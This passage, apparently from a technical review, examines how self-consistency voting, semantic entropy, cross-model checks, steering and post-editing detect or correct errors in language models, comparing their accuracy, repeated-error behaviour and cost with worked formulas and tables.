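Semantic entropy measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning. Among the detectors in the table that need no training, it is the best when errors vary between samples, but it is no better than chance when the same error recurs. This is expected, because answers that all mean the same thing have zero entropy. The other detectors' results are more informative, because a detector that doesn't measure agreement could in principle have stayed accurate. The probe's accuracy also fell sharply, though less than semantic entropy's.

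Newer models repeat errors too, although the evidence is less direct. *MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that process mortgage applications, has two sets of documents for each question. When a model made an error on one set, an error on the other was 3.0 times as likely for a Mistral model, 6.8 times for GPT-5.5 and 10.7 times for a Gemini model. The paper attributes the overwhelming majority of errors to the models' false beliefs rather than chance.

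Differences in difficulty also raise this ratio, so that conclusion is too strong. Suppose a model always gets half of the questions right and guesses on the other half, with a 50% chance of error on each guess. After one error, the chance of another is 50%, because the question must be one it guesses on. After a right answer, the chance of an error is about 17%. The ratio is 3, the same as Mistral's, although this model has no false beliefs. The higher ratios are harder to explain this way, but showing that a model has a false belief requires checking whether its two wrong answers are the same.

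### The collision index

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measures exactly that. The collision index is the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem, drawn at random from the samples, are identical. If a model gives $n$ wrong answers to a problem and $n_a$ of them are the answer $a$, the index is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

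Suppose six wrong answers consist of one answer given four times and two others given once each. Then

$$C = \frac{4\cdot 3 + 1\cdot 0 + 1\cdot 0}{6\cdot 5} = \frac{12}{30} = 0.4.$$

The index would be 0 if all six answers differed and 1 if they were all the same.

The index matters most when right answers are in the minority. Suppose three of eight samples are right. If two of the five wrong samples give the same answer and the other three each give a different one, the index is 0.1 and the right answer wins the vote three to two. If four of the wrong samples give the same answer, the index is 0.6 and that answer wins four to three, even though the model is equally accurate on each sample in both cases.

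Althoubi tested whether reasoning before answering makes wrong answers more alike. The main comparison used the 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, a family of open models that can switch reasoning on or off with the same weights. This avoids a problem with comparing a reasoning model to an ordinary one, which is that the two usually also differ in size and training. Each Qwen3 version answered 1,171 problems from five benchmarks, eight times with reasoning on and eight times with it off. Four other models brought the total to 74,944 samples, half of them from the Qwen3 comparison.

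Three of the five benchmarks, MATH-500, AIME and AMC, are sets of mathematics problems with open answers. The other two are multiple-choice. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, and MMLU-Pro has exam questions with up to ten. The last column gives the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right, where a vote can easily go wrong.

| Benchmark | Model size | Collision index, reasoning off → on | Problems at risk, reasoning off → on |
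|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 8B | 0.38 → 0.51 | 11.4% → 3.4% |
| | 32B | 0.30 → 0.49 | 11.8% → 3.0% |
| AIME | 8B | 0.14 → 0.26 | 79.8% → 17.0% |
| | 32B | 0.10 → 0.19 | 78.7% → 13.9% |
| AMC | 8B | 0.22 → 0.25 | 30.5% → 6.0% |
| | 32B | 0.16 → 0.59 | 31.4% → 4.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 8B | 0.65 → 0.77 | 47.0% → 33.9% |
| | 32B | 0.61 → 0.74 | 38.8% → 27.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 8B | 0.60 → 0.75 | 21.4% → 15.0% |
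| | 32B | 0.59 → 0.77 | 18.6% → 11.4% |

Reasoning raised the collision index in all ten comparisons. If it had no effect, the probability of ten rises would be $2^{-10}$, or about 0.1%. However, the comparisons involve only two models, so they are not fully independent, and four of the ten confidence intervals include zero. Althoubi also repeated the analysis using only problems on which the model made at least two errors in both modes. The index rose in all nine comparisons that had enough problems left, so the result is not merely due to reasoning leaving only the hardest problems unsolved.

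Faulty answer keys could explain part of the rise. If the key to a question is wrong, a model that reasons well may give the correct answer eight times, and the grader will record eight identical errors. Without reasoning, the same model might give several different answers.

Reasoning also reduced the average share of problems at risk from 36.9% to 13.6%. Far fewer errors remain, but they are more alike and so harder to outvote. Even so, reasoning doesn't make voting less useful overall. On MATH-500, going from one sample to eight closed about a quarter of the gap to perfect accuracy for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. On the other four benchmarks, voting closed 16% of the gap for reasoning models and 9% for non-reasoning models.

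The reduction was much smaller on multiple-choice questions (1.4 to 1.6 times) than on mathematics problems (3.4 to 6.5 times). The factor of 2.7 is therefore a poor estimate for questions that depend more on knowledge than on calculation.

### Giving confident answers more votes

If wrong answers came with lower confidence, a program could outvote them by giving confident answers more weight. Althoubi tried seven ways of doing this, using signals such as token probabilities, output length and a probe, with eight model settings and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than plain voting after correction for the number of tests. Before correction, five had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 14 expected by chance.

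The weighted and plain votes picked the same answer in 98.5% of cases. When they disagreed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. If plain voting was right in the rest of these disagreements, weighting raised accuracy by only about 0.2 percentage points. Wang and colleagues found much the same in the original self-consistency experiments, where weighting votes by probability did no better than counting them.

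The same confidence signal can indicate a right answer in one setting and a wrong answer in another. In a formula that combined six signals for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, a high probability for the final answer counted as evidence that the answer was right when reasoning was off, but wrong when reasoning was on. One explanation is that a long chain of reasoning commits the model to an answer before it writes that answer down, so the final probability reflects how strongly it is committed.

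In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 samples per question from Qwen2.5-7B and measured the margin by which each sample's chosen option letter was more probable than the next most likely one. Even samples that disagreed with the most common answer typically had margins of hundreds of millions to one. Across different questions, right answers had large margins slightly more often than wrong ones. Among answers to the same question, which a weighted vote has to choose between, the margins of right and wrong answers did not detectably differ.

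### Losing on most questions and gaining on average

Bahuguna's main result compares plain voting with a single sample on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. Two small models without special training for reasoning answered each question 64 times. The vote was less likely to be right than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Yet voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

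Voting over many samples can lower the chance of a right answer on most questions and still raise average accuracy, if the total loss on those questions is smaller than the total gain on the rest. For example, a model might be right 20% of the time on six of ten questions, where it usually gives one particular wrong answer, and 60% of the time on the other four. One sample per question gets an average of $6 \times 0.2 + 4 \times 0.6 = 3.6$ questions right. A vote over many samples gets the first six wrong and the other four right, which raises average accuracy from 36% to 40%.

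The loss from voting is also limited to about 50 points on any question, because a right answer can lose a large vote only if its chance per sample is no more than 50%. With four options, the right answer can win with a chance just above 25%, so voting can raise accuracy by almost 75 points. The largest changes Bahuguna observed were within these limits, with losses of 47 and 46 points for the two models and gains of 66 and 70.

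Voting helped on average, which is what matters to someone who wants as many right answers as possible. On most of the questions where voting did harm, the model would probably have been wrong without it too. The share of questions harmed matters more to someone who wants to keep right answers that the model rarely gives, or who treats a unanimous vote as proof that an answer is right.

Qwen's average gain is uncertain because it came entirely from the 47 questions that Bahuguna used to form hypotheses, which were easier than the 151 used to test them. On those 151, Qwen's accuracy was 31.8% with and without voting. Llama's accuracy on the 151 rose from 25.2% to 30.5% with voting, but it started at the level of random guessing.

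The study covers only one benchmark, whose question writers deliberately made the wrong options plausible. Both models are small and old. Bahuguna also tried to test three reasoning models, but one was unavailable and the others reached the output limit the budget allowed before giving enough answers. Althoubi's results partly fill this gap. They suggest that reasoning reduces the number of questions on which voting does harm, but not to zero.

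Bahuguna tested whether a program could detect the cases where voting does harm and skip the vote. The program draws eight samples, accepts the leading answer if at least 75% agree, and otherwise takes a vote over 64. For Qwen, its accuracy was 36.8%, compared with 36.9% for always voting. It saved computation, using an average of 40 samples per question, but didn't improve accuracy. When at least three quarters of all the samples agreed, Qwen's leading answer was right 52.5% of the time and Llama's 28.6%. Llama's answers were no more reliable when the samples agreed than when they didn't.

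### What agreement is still good for

Agreement predicts correctness in most studies, including those critical of voting, but wrong answers can also be consistent. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 questions from finance exams and financial reports. They varied each question in up to ten ways, for instance by rewording it, reordering the options or translating it. Of all the errors, 60% had a consistency score of at least 0.8, where 1 means that the answer never changed.

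Almost 90% of all answers had a high consistency score. Of these, 5.8% were wrong, compared with 34% of the less consistent answers, so low consistency is a useful warning. Discarding the less consistent answers lowered the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%, but anyone who treats the remaining answers as verified will still accept some wrong ones.

How well agreement indicates correctness also varies with the model. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 samples that students had collected from three versions of GPT-4.1 on GPQA Diamond and AIME. Agreement among 50 samples was associated with correctness in all 12 settings, though never strongly. The largest version's samples agreed the most, but their agreement was the least useful signal of correctness. On GPQA Diamond, its majority answer was wrong 52% of the time overall and 48% of the time when at least 80% of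 samples agreed. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini with step-by-step prompts, the majority answer was wrong 42% of the time overall and 28% of the time at that level of agreement.

Ding found a safer use for agreement: deciding when to stop sampling. A program that stopped once the answers had settled used 60% fewer samples on average than a vote over all 50, with the same error rate. The program only has to predict whether more samples would change the agreed answer, not whether that answer is true.

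Another reply is that models are often less consistent than the critics suggest. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) splits the errors of several reasoning models into a systematic part and a random part. The random part grew as the models reasoned for longer, and combining several answers reduced it. This need not contradict Althoubi's finding that reasoning makes wrong answers more alike, because *The Hot Mess of AI* compares longer reasoning with shorter reasoning and measures variation among all answers, not only the wrong ones. If a model gives the right answer half the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, its answers vary a great deal, but its collision index is 1 because its wrong answers are all the same.

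Changing the prompt can reveal some errors that resampling the same prompt misses. On multiple-choice questions, part of the agreement between samples comes from position bias, a tendency to pick options at certain places in the list. Ding tested this by shuffling the options on 48 questions from GPQA Diamond. Across all the orders, GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer was the same option, regardless of its position, on only 35% of the questions, compared with 56% for the larger GPT-4.1. Voting across different orders would therefore expose much of this false agreement.

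Rewording the question has limits as well. In the finance study, 77.7% of the highly consistent errors were identical in every version of the question. A high figure is expected, because Zhang and colleagues selected these errors for their consistency. But the identical errors still make up about 47% of all the errors in the study, and no vote over those versions could have corrected them.

High consistency is not a reliable way to choose between models either. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, measured a different kind of consistency, which is whether a model that has written something to meet a requirement later agrees that it does. Among ten models, the more consistent ones repeated more clinical mistakes from a physician-confirmed set. Ten models is a small sample, and the study doesn't establish that consistency caused the mistakes.

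### Facts and reasoning problems

Most of this evidence comes from reasoning problems. Althoubi, Bahuguna and Ding used mathematics or graduate-level science questions, and the finance questions mix knowledge with calculation. Of these studies, only the one by Tan and colleagues tests whether models repeat false facts in their own words.

The difference in format favours voting on facts, because random wrong guesses match less often when there are more possible answers. With four options, two random wrong guesses match a third of the time, but they would rarely match on a question about who directs an institute. Real errors can match far more often than random guesses would. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3's wrong answers matched about 60% of the time even without reasoning, compared with about 11% for random wrong guesses.

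A model that learned a wrong date in training may also repeat it in every sample, so voting should help with facts the model has only partly learned and do little for facts it has learned wrongly.

### Asking a different model

If one model's samples share its misconceptions, asking another model can help, but only if the two make different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found little overlap between the self-consistent errors of Qwen2.5-14B and Llama 3.1 70B. Llama consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen made a self-consistent error.

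In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice exam questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. In another collection of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, two models that were both wrong chose the same option 42% of the time, compared with about 13% at random.

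The two findings are compatible because their rates are calculated over different sets of questions. Suppose the first model makes 100 errors and the second is right on 80 of those questions. If the two models give the same wrong answer on 60% of the other 20, they share 12 of the first model's 100 errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a third measure. It takes five answers from each model and divides the number of pairs with the same wrong answer by the number with at least one wrong answer.

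A second model is therefore a useful check mainly because it often answers correctly. On questions it can't answer reliably, its agreement is weak evidence that an answer is right. In Ding's data, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 of 46 questions and chose the same wrong option on ten of them. In the finance study, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both consistently wrong on 159 of 4,264 items, 3.5 times as many as independent errors would produce. Some questions are hard for every model, so errors are unlikely to be independent, and a program that assumes they are will overestimate the chance that an agreed answer is right.

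Tan and colleagues used a second model to improve detection of self-consistent errors. They gave it the question and the first model's answer, read its activations with a probe, and combined that probe's score with the score from a probe on the first model. For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, this raised the AUROC from 0.73 to 0.83. In another test, on answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a probe on Llama 3.1 70B alone scored 0.87, compared with 0.83 for a probe on Qwen2.5-7B itself. The checker therefore doesn't need access to the model that wrote the answer. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model also scored 0.87, so size may have mattered more than model family. This fits Ma and Zhang's finding that a second model helped to override a vote when the second model was more accurate.

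### Finch-Zk

*Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (Goel, Schwartz and Qi, 2025) describes Finch-Zk, a system from Amazon that combines reworded prompts, several models and post-editing. The system needs neither a search engine nor access to activations.

1. The program writes several versions of the user's prompt, for example by rephrasing it or asking for step-by-step reasoning.
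2. It collects ten answers, picking a random version and a random model each time.
3. It splits the original answer into sentences. A judge model compares each sentence with each of the ten answers and scores it 0 if the answer supports it, 1 if the answer contradicts it, and 0.5 if there is too little information.
4. It computes a weighted average of these scores. With equal weights, a sentence that six answers contradict, two support and two leave open gets $(6 + 2 \times 0.5)/10 = 0.7$.
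5. Another model rewrites the doubtful sentences, using the contradictions as evidence. It then revises the whole answer with the sampled answers as a reference.

In one example, a short biography of the computer scientist Leslie Lamport listed Berkeley as the university where he earned his doctorate. The other answers contradicted this, and Finch-Zk changed it to Brandeis, which is correct. Finch-Zk didn't need a search because at least one of the models could supply the correct university.

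Goel and colleagues tested detection on FELM, a set of 847 questions and answers from various fields in which people had marked the false statements. Finch-Zk, which checks a text against samples from several models, had an F1 score of 49.2 for individual sentences, compared with 46.8 for SelfCheckGPT, which uses samples from one model. Finch-Zk still scored 48.5 when all its samples came from a single model, so using several models made little difference to finding false sentences. It helped somewhat more in judging whole answers (65.1 compared with 62.0).

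The correction experiment used GPQA Diamond, so the main test was again one of reasoning. Finch-Zk raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 71.7% to 75.8%, while plain self-consistency reached 73.2%. Without the other models, Finch-Zk's accuracy was 71.7%, the same as with no correction, which suggests that the whole gain came from asking different models. But the experiment is too small to settle this, because the gain is only eight questions out of 198. With five samples instead of ten, the full system scored 71.2%, slightly below the uncorrected answers.

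The reported gains in whole-response accuracy are less believable. For Llama 4 Maverick, a judge model with access to reference explanations rated 42.9% of the original responses and 90.9% of the corrected ones as accurate. But only 76.8% of the corrected responses gave the right option, so the judge must have rated many responses with a wrong final answer as accurate.

Three people compared Claude Sonnet 4's answers to 50 factual questions from Natural Questions before and after Finch-Zk corrected them, and they preferred the corrected version in 42 cases. The corrected answers were also about 50% longer, and the judges liked the added detail, so the preference doesn't show how many false statements Finch-Zk removed.

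Goel and colleagues warn that agreement among models may amplify biases that the models share. This risk is worse when a system corrects answers than when it only flags them. If the original answer is right and most of the other models share a misconception, Finch-Zk will flag the true statement and may replace it with the misconception. The paper doesn't report how often this happened. The procedure also costs about 40 times as much as a single answer.

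## Which method gives more for the same cost?

Finch-Zk costs about 40 times as much as a single answer, while a steering vector adds a few per cent to the running time. With a difference that large, accuracy alone isn't enough to choose a method. The methods also need different resources, since voting uses tokens, post-editing uses searches and time, and steering requires labelled examples and access to the weights.

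### What each method costs

| Method | Calls and tokens per answer | Delay | Search | Preparation | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | One call | – | No | None | Text |
| Voting over $m$ samples | $m$ calls | Short if the samples run in parallel | No | None | Text |
| Universal Self-Consistency | $k$ samples, then one call that reads them all | Two steps | No | None | Text |
| Integrative Decoding | $k$ samples, then $k$ parallel runs | Two steps | No | None | Token probabilities |
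| Progressive hints | At least two calls | One call after another | No | Worked examples | Text |
| Chain-of-Verification | Draft, check questions, answers to them, final version | Several steps | Optional | Worked examples | Text |
| Post-editing with search | Draft, queries, a check per passage, edits where needed | Several steps plus the searches | Yes | None for a prompted editor, training for a small one | Text |
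| DoLa | One call | 1% to 8% longer | No | Choice of layers | Inner layers |
| Steering vector | One call | 3% to 12% longer | No | Labelled examples, tuning, tests for damage | Weights |
| Training the model to decline | One call | None, unless the model writes out a check | No | A training run | Weights |

Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) timed three steering methods on Google's Gemma 2 9B in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*. An answer took 0.45 seconds without steering, 0.50 with Inference-Time Intervention, 0.47 with SADI, and 0.46 with their own method, AUSteer. AUSteer rescales at most 100 individual activation values, while most methods shift thousands. None of the three needed extra memory. The tasks were mostly commonsense questions, mathematics and writing, not tests for hallucination, but the added computation should be about the same whatever the edit is for.

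Preparing AUSteer took 15 to 19 minutes, roughly the time the model needs for 2,000 to 2,500 plain answers. A vote over three samples requires two extra answers per question, so AUSteer takes less total time than even this small vote after about 1,000 questions, excluding tuning. The best strength ranged from 8 to 100 and the best number of activations from 2 to 100, depending on the model and task, so a developer has to search for good settings again for each new task. A search with 100 examples took about five minutes on one task. The developer also has to test whether steering has reduced the model's abilities.

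Drawing samples in parallel saves time only if the hardware has spare capacity. When Cheng and colleagues timed Integrative Decoding with four samples on a GPU that was handling 64 questions at once, each token of the final answer took 11 times as long as with greedy decoding. A customer of a commercial model may not notice the delay but still pays for every sample.

Input tokens are also cheaper than output tokens. *Batch-of-Thought* (Yang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o prices of $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At those prices, checking a claim against a 2,000-token passage and writing a 50-token verdict costs 0.55 cents, excluding the search for the passage. Sampling another 500-token answer to a 100-token question costs about the same, 0.53 cents.

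The developer of a closed model can use both steering and external methods, but outsiders can't steer it. Steering adds so little computation per answer that even a small gain may be worthwhile for the developer. An outsider who wants to steer has to switch to an open model, and if that model is less accurate, steering has to make up the difference before it gives any net gain.

### What more samples buy

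Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, argues that strong models now make too few random errors for voting to be worth the extra samples. Loo tested two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 and had a second model pick the answer the samples agreed on most. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 98% of the time with one sample, 99.2% with three and 99.6% with 15.

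Going from one sample to three took about 170 extra samples for each additional right answer, and going from three to 15 took 3,000. On the factual questions of HotpotQA, the smaller Flash-Lite model gained only 0.4 percentage points from 20 samples, or one more right answer on the 250 questions Loo tested.

Flash-Lite's accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at about ten samples and fell slightly beyond 15. Loo concludes that extra samples can add noise to problems the model already solves, but with 250 questions the drop could also be chance. Or it could come from the second model having to read so many solutions at once, a problem that simply counting votes would avoid. The gains were small partly because there were few errors to correct. With 15 samples, Gemini 2.5 Pro's error rate fell from 2% to 0.4%, a drop of four fifths.

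Extra samples keep helping for longer on tasks where models make more errors. When Cheng and colleagues had models list the achievements of computer scientists, Integrative Decoding improved by roughly the same amount each time the number of samples doubled, up to 16, though each gain took twice as much additional computation as the one before. The gains tended to be larger for larger models, so a stronger model doesn't always benefit less from sampling. Universal Self-Consistency did not improve reliably with more samples, and often picked the first answer in its prompt.

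Voting over very few answers can raise the cost without improving accuracy. In the GPT-4o experiments of Yang and colleagues, a vote over three answers roughly tripled the cost and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points on GPQA's science questions. It also lowered accuracy by 0.2 points on WinoGrande's commonsense questions, which is only about three questions out of 1,267. Yang and colleagues attribute the losses to sampling noise, but they used temperature 0 for single answers and 0.7 for votes, so the higher temperature may explain part of the loss.

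The gain from voting also depends on how often the wrong answers match. In *Which Answers Agree?*, Gui, Chen and Shen (2026) consider a question with 20 stored answers, eight of them right, and draw nine at random for a vote. The vote is right 20.5% of the time if the 12 wrong answers are all the same, and 97.8% if they are all different.

This suggests that a developer can choose the size of a vote by running one trial with many samples per question and storing the answers themselves, not only whether each was right. The developer can then use Gui and colleagues' method to calculate the exact accuracy of every smaller vote on the same pool from the stored counts, without calling the model again.

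### Stopping when early answers agree

If a program is set to draw 41 samples and the first 21 all give the same answer, the other 20 can't change the result. Stopping then avoids almost half the sampling, the most any rule can save if it must always return the same winner as the full vote.

Reducing the number of samples further requires stopping while the result could still change. Loo cites two methods that do this. Adaptive-Consistency stops once the answers have converged, and used up to 7.9 times fewer samples with less than a 0.1% loss in accuracy. A later method also takes into account the reasoning in each sample, and used about 70% fewer samples with a similarly small loss.

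Stopping early when samples agree reduces the number of samples a vote needs, but it doesn't correct errors that the full vote would miss. Suppose a program draws three samples and accepts their answer if all three agree. Otherwise, it draws 12 more and takes a vote among all 15. If the model gives the right answer 90% of the time and its wrong answers all differ, the first three agree 73% of the time, so the program needs 6.3 samples on average instead of 15. If the model gives the same wrong answer every time, the program also stops after three samples and returns that answer.

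### Methods compared on the same questions

Few studies test different kinds of methods on the same questions. Cheng and colleagues compared seven methods against greedy decoding on six open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Only DoLa uses the network's inner layers, while the other six sample several answers. Two of those six, both called self-endorsement, split each sampled answer into facts and check how many of the other samples support each fact.

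The gains below are averages over the six models, in percentage points. The times are for four samples per question with Llama 3, relative to greedy decoding.

| Method | Time | TruthfulQA | Biographies | LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoLa | not timed | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Universal Self-Consistency | 9 times | +1.7 | +1.0 | −0.1 |
| Reflecting on all samples and rewriting | 19 times | +2.6 | +1.5 | −15.6 |
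| Extracting what samples share and rewriting (FSC) | 19 times | +2.2 | +0.7 | −12.2 |
| Self-endorsement, selecting an answer | 82 times | +2.0 | +3.1 | −0.7 |
| Self-endorsement, writing a new answer | 71 times | +0.6 | +4.2 | −13.5 |
| Integrative Decoding | 11 times | +7.1 | +8.3 | +4.9 |

Integrative Decoding had the largest average gain on every test and was among the sampling methods that used less compute. Three of the methods that used the most compute write a new answer, and their scores fell sharply on LongFact because those answers left out so many facts.

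The methods in this comparison didn't use quite the same amount of compute. On LongFact, Integrative Decoding used 16 samples, while Universal Self-Consistency and the first two rewriting methods in the table used four, because more would not fit in many models' prompts. On the other two tests, the researchers used whichever number of samples, up to 16, worked best for each of several methods, so the gains may have taken more computing time than the table shows.

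*Do I Really Know?* (Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues, 2026) uses TriviaQA questions to compare sampling with training. In the sampling baseline, the model writes one answer at temperature 0 and several more at temperature 1. It returns the first answer if at least half of the others support it, and otherwise declines. One training method teaches the model to refuse questions it previously got wrong. The other, VeriFY, teaches it to write a check question after its first answer, answer that, answer the original question again, and decline if its two answers to the original question conflict. VeriFY's training skips the wrong answers in its examples so the model doesn't learn them.

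| Model | Method | Right | Wrong | Wrong answers avoided per right answer lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 77.0% | 22.0% | – |
| | Sampling | 74.0% | 11.3% | 3.6 |
| | Refusal training | 64.3% | 6.9% | 1.2 |
| | VeriFY | 74.7% | 10.0% | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 79.9% | 14.8% | – |
| | Sampling | 58.4% | 2.1% | 0.6 |
| | Refusal training | 70.2% | 9.5% | 0.5 |
| | VeriFY | 75.8% | 9.7% | 1.2 |

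Sampling did almost as well as VeriFY on Gemma but much worse than VeriFY on Llama. The researchers suspect that some models are bad at judging whether two of their own answers agree. If so, a better judge could bring sampling closer to VeriFY. On three other question sets, the two methods again gave similar results on Gemma.

VeriFY's training took about 12 hours on four large GPUs per model. After that, each question needs only one call, though a longer one. Sampling needs no training but requires several answers and checks for every question. The paper doesn't give the number of samples, so we don't know how many questions it would take for training to use less compute overall. Neither training method edits activations while the model writes.

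The clearest comparison of extra evidence with extra samples comes from medicine. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 open models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. Average accuracy was 73.5% without evidence and 94.1% when the prompt included a short explanation that clinicians had written to support the right answer. Because the clinicians knew the answer, this is an upper limit on what evidence can do, not a realistic search result.

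Accuracy was 76.0% with passages retrieved from Radiopaedia, a radiology reference site, and 78.1% with a multi-step search. It was only 74.0% when retrieved text filled the whole prompt, and answers took 50% longer. Real searches thus achieved at most about a fifth of the gain from ideal evidence. However, 8.0% of the answers from the multi-step search were confident errors that could harm patients, compared with 5.7% for the simpler search.

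Wind and colleagues also tested voting on eight of the models, in most cases with 20 samples.

| Evidence in the prompt | One answer | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3% | 80.0% |
| Retrieved passages | 80.8% | 81.2% |
| Clinicians' explanation plus one distracting sentence | 94.5% | 94.6% |

For these models, one search gained 1.5 points, while voting with up to 19 extra answers gained 0.7. With 200 questions, these gains are too close to rank, but the search probably took much less compute. Good evidence gained 15 points, so improving the search seems more promising than adding votes. In this study, the evidence was in the prompt before the model answered, but a post-editor depends on the same kind of search.

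A vote among three different models was slightly less accurate on average than the best of the three used alone, which would also cost less to run. However, finding the best model requires testing them first. The study did not include any internal interventions.

### Why gains from separate papers can't be ranked

None of these comparisons includes a method that edits activations while the model generates text. Feng and colleagues compared several steering methods with one another, but not with voting or post-editing. Ranking all these methods would therefore mean comparing gains from separate papers.

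On the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, steering looks better or worse than voting depending on which models one compares. In the original self-consistency experiments, voting over 40 samples gained 4.2 points with PaLM. In the tests by Feng and colleagues, the better version of AUSteer gained 5.8 points with Llama 2 7B, but only 0.6 with Gemma 2 9B and 0.8 with Qwen3-8B. The Gemma and Qwen models already answered about 87% of the questions correctly, so they had less to gain.

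DoLa's results changed even more. Chuang and colleagues reported gains of 12 to 17 points on TruthfulQA for the original LLaMA models, but the six later models in the table above scored slightly lower on average with DoLa. Unlike the original LLaMA models, those models were trained to follow instructions, and that training may already have produced much of the improvement DoLa offers.

Papers also differ in how they count questions the model declines to answer and in how many samples or searches they allow. Ranking the methods fairly would require running them on the same model and questions, with the same limit on compute and searches.

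### When a correction does more harm than good

A method's repair and harm rates determine whether it helps a particular model. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy before correction, $r$ the repair rate and $h$ the harm rate. The accuracy afterwards is

$$a' = a(1-h) + (1-a)\,r.$$

The correction helps only if it repairs more answers than it spoils, so $(1-a)\,r$ must be larger than $a\,h$. Solving for $a$ gives

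$$a < \frac{r}{r+h}.$$

With a repair rate of 40% and a harm rate of 5%, the break-even accuracy is $0.40/0.45$, or about 89%. Per 100 questions, a model that starts at 80% corrects 8 of its 20 wrong answers and spoils 4 of its 80 right ones, so it ends at 84%. A model that starts at 95% corrects 2 answers and spoils 4.75, so it ends at about 92%.

A model with 95% accuracy gives 19 right answers for every wrong one, so the repair rate has to be more than 19 times the harm rate for correction to raise accuracy. With a 40% repair rate, the harm rate would have to be below 2.1%, or below 0.4% for a model with 99% accuracy.

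The repair and harm rates that Stav and colleagues found when models reconsidered their own answers lead to very different break-even points.

| Task | Model | Repair rate | Harm rate | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic problems with checkable answers | DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% | 0.5% | 99% |
| Hard reasoning, multiple choice | DeepSeek V3.1 | 11% | 8% | 58% |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 38% | 34% |
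| Expert questions, multiple choice | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16% | 27% | 37% |

Reconsidering is safe for almost any model on the logic problems. On the other tasks, it helps only a model that is wrong much of the time. The break-even points are approximate because the rates would change somewhat with the starting accuracy.

Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they had a model critique each answer and try again if necessary, for up to five rounds. On a test of spotting spam text messages, GPT-4o improved from 79.6% to 85.4%, Llama 3.3 70B barely changed, from 92.0% to 92.5%, and Qwen3-Next-80B fell from 94.6% to 90.0%. Starting accuracy doesn't fully explain these differences, since Qwen3-Next-80B also lost 5.1 points on medical research questions, where it had started at 73.2%.

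A correction can also be above break-even and still not be worth its price. If it costs $c$ per question and an additional right answer is worth $v$, it pays only if

$$v\,\big[(1-a)\,r - a\,h\big] > c.$$

In the 80% example, the net gain is four right answers per 100 questions. If the correction costs 2 cents per question, each additional right answer costs 50 cents, which is cheap for medical advice but expensive for a trivia game. This formula gives equal weight to the errors a correction introduces and the errors it fixes, but users may consider it worse to lose a right answer.

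### Correcting only the answers that look wrong

A system can lower both the cost and the harm by revising only the answers that seem doubtful. The warning can come from disagreement between samples, a probe, or a comparison with evidence. Suppose the warning flags a share $d$ of the wrong answers and a share $q$ of the right ones. If the editor would repair and spoil the flagged answers at its usual rates, the repair rate for the whole system becomes $dr$ and the harm rate $qh$. The share of answers it has to revise is

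$$(1-a)\,d + a\,q.$$

Suppose the same editor has a 40% repair rate and a 5% harm rate, and a warning flags 70% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones.

| Starting accuracy | After revising everything | After revising flagged answers | Share of answers revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 84.0% | 85.2% | 22% |
| 95% | 92.3% | 95.9% | 13% |

The system repairs fewer errors than before but spoils far fewer right answers, so the break-even point rises from 89% to 98%. Real systems will probably do a little worse, because an editor may be most likely to spoil the right answers that look doubtful.

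In the heart guidelines study, the checker caught an estimated 39% of the errors and flagged about 2% of the correct claims. Rewriting repaired 64% of the distinct errors flagged and spoiled 20% of the wrongly flagged claims. These figures imply a repair rate of about 25%, a harm rate of about 0.5%, and again a break-even point of about 98%. So although more than half of the checker's flags were wrong, the system could still help a model whose claims were about 95% correct. This rough estimate leaves out the content that the editor weakened.

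The warning also costs money. Suppose a plain answer costs 1 unit and a search with revision costs 4. Revising every answer then costs 5 units per question. If the system first draws ten samples to look for disagreement and then revises 13% of the answers, the total is $1 + 10 + 0.13 \times 4$, or about 11.5 units. This is more than twice the cost of revising every answer, though it spoils fewer right answers. Replacing the samples with a probe, which costs almost nothing to run, reduces the total to about 1.5 units.

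A developer can save a lot by using a probe to decide when to search. Neither probes nor semantic entropy is always more reliable. Semantic entropy beat a simple probe in tests by Farquhar and colleagues, but probes did better on errors that recur in every sample.

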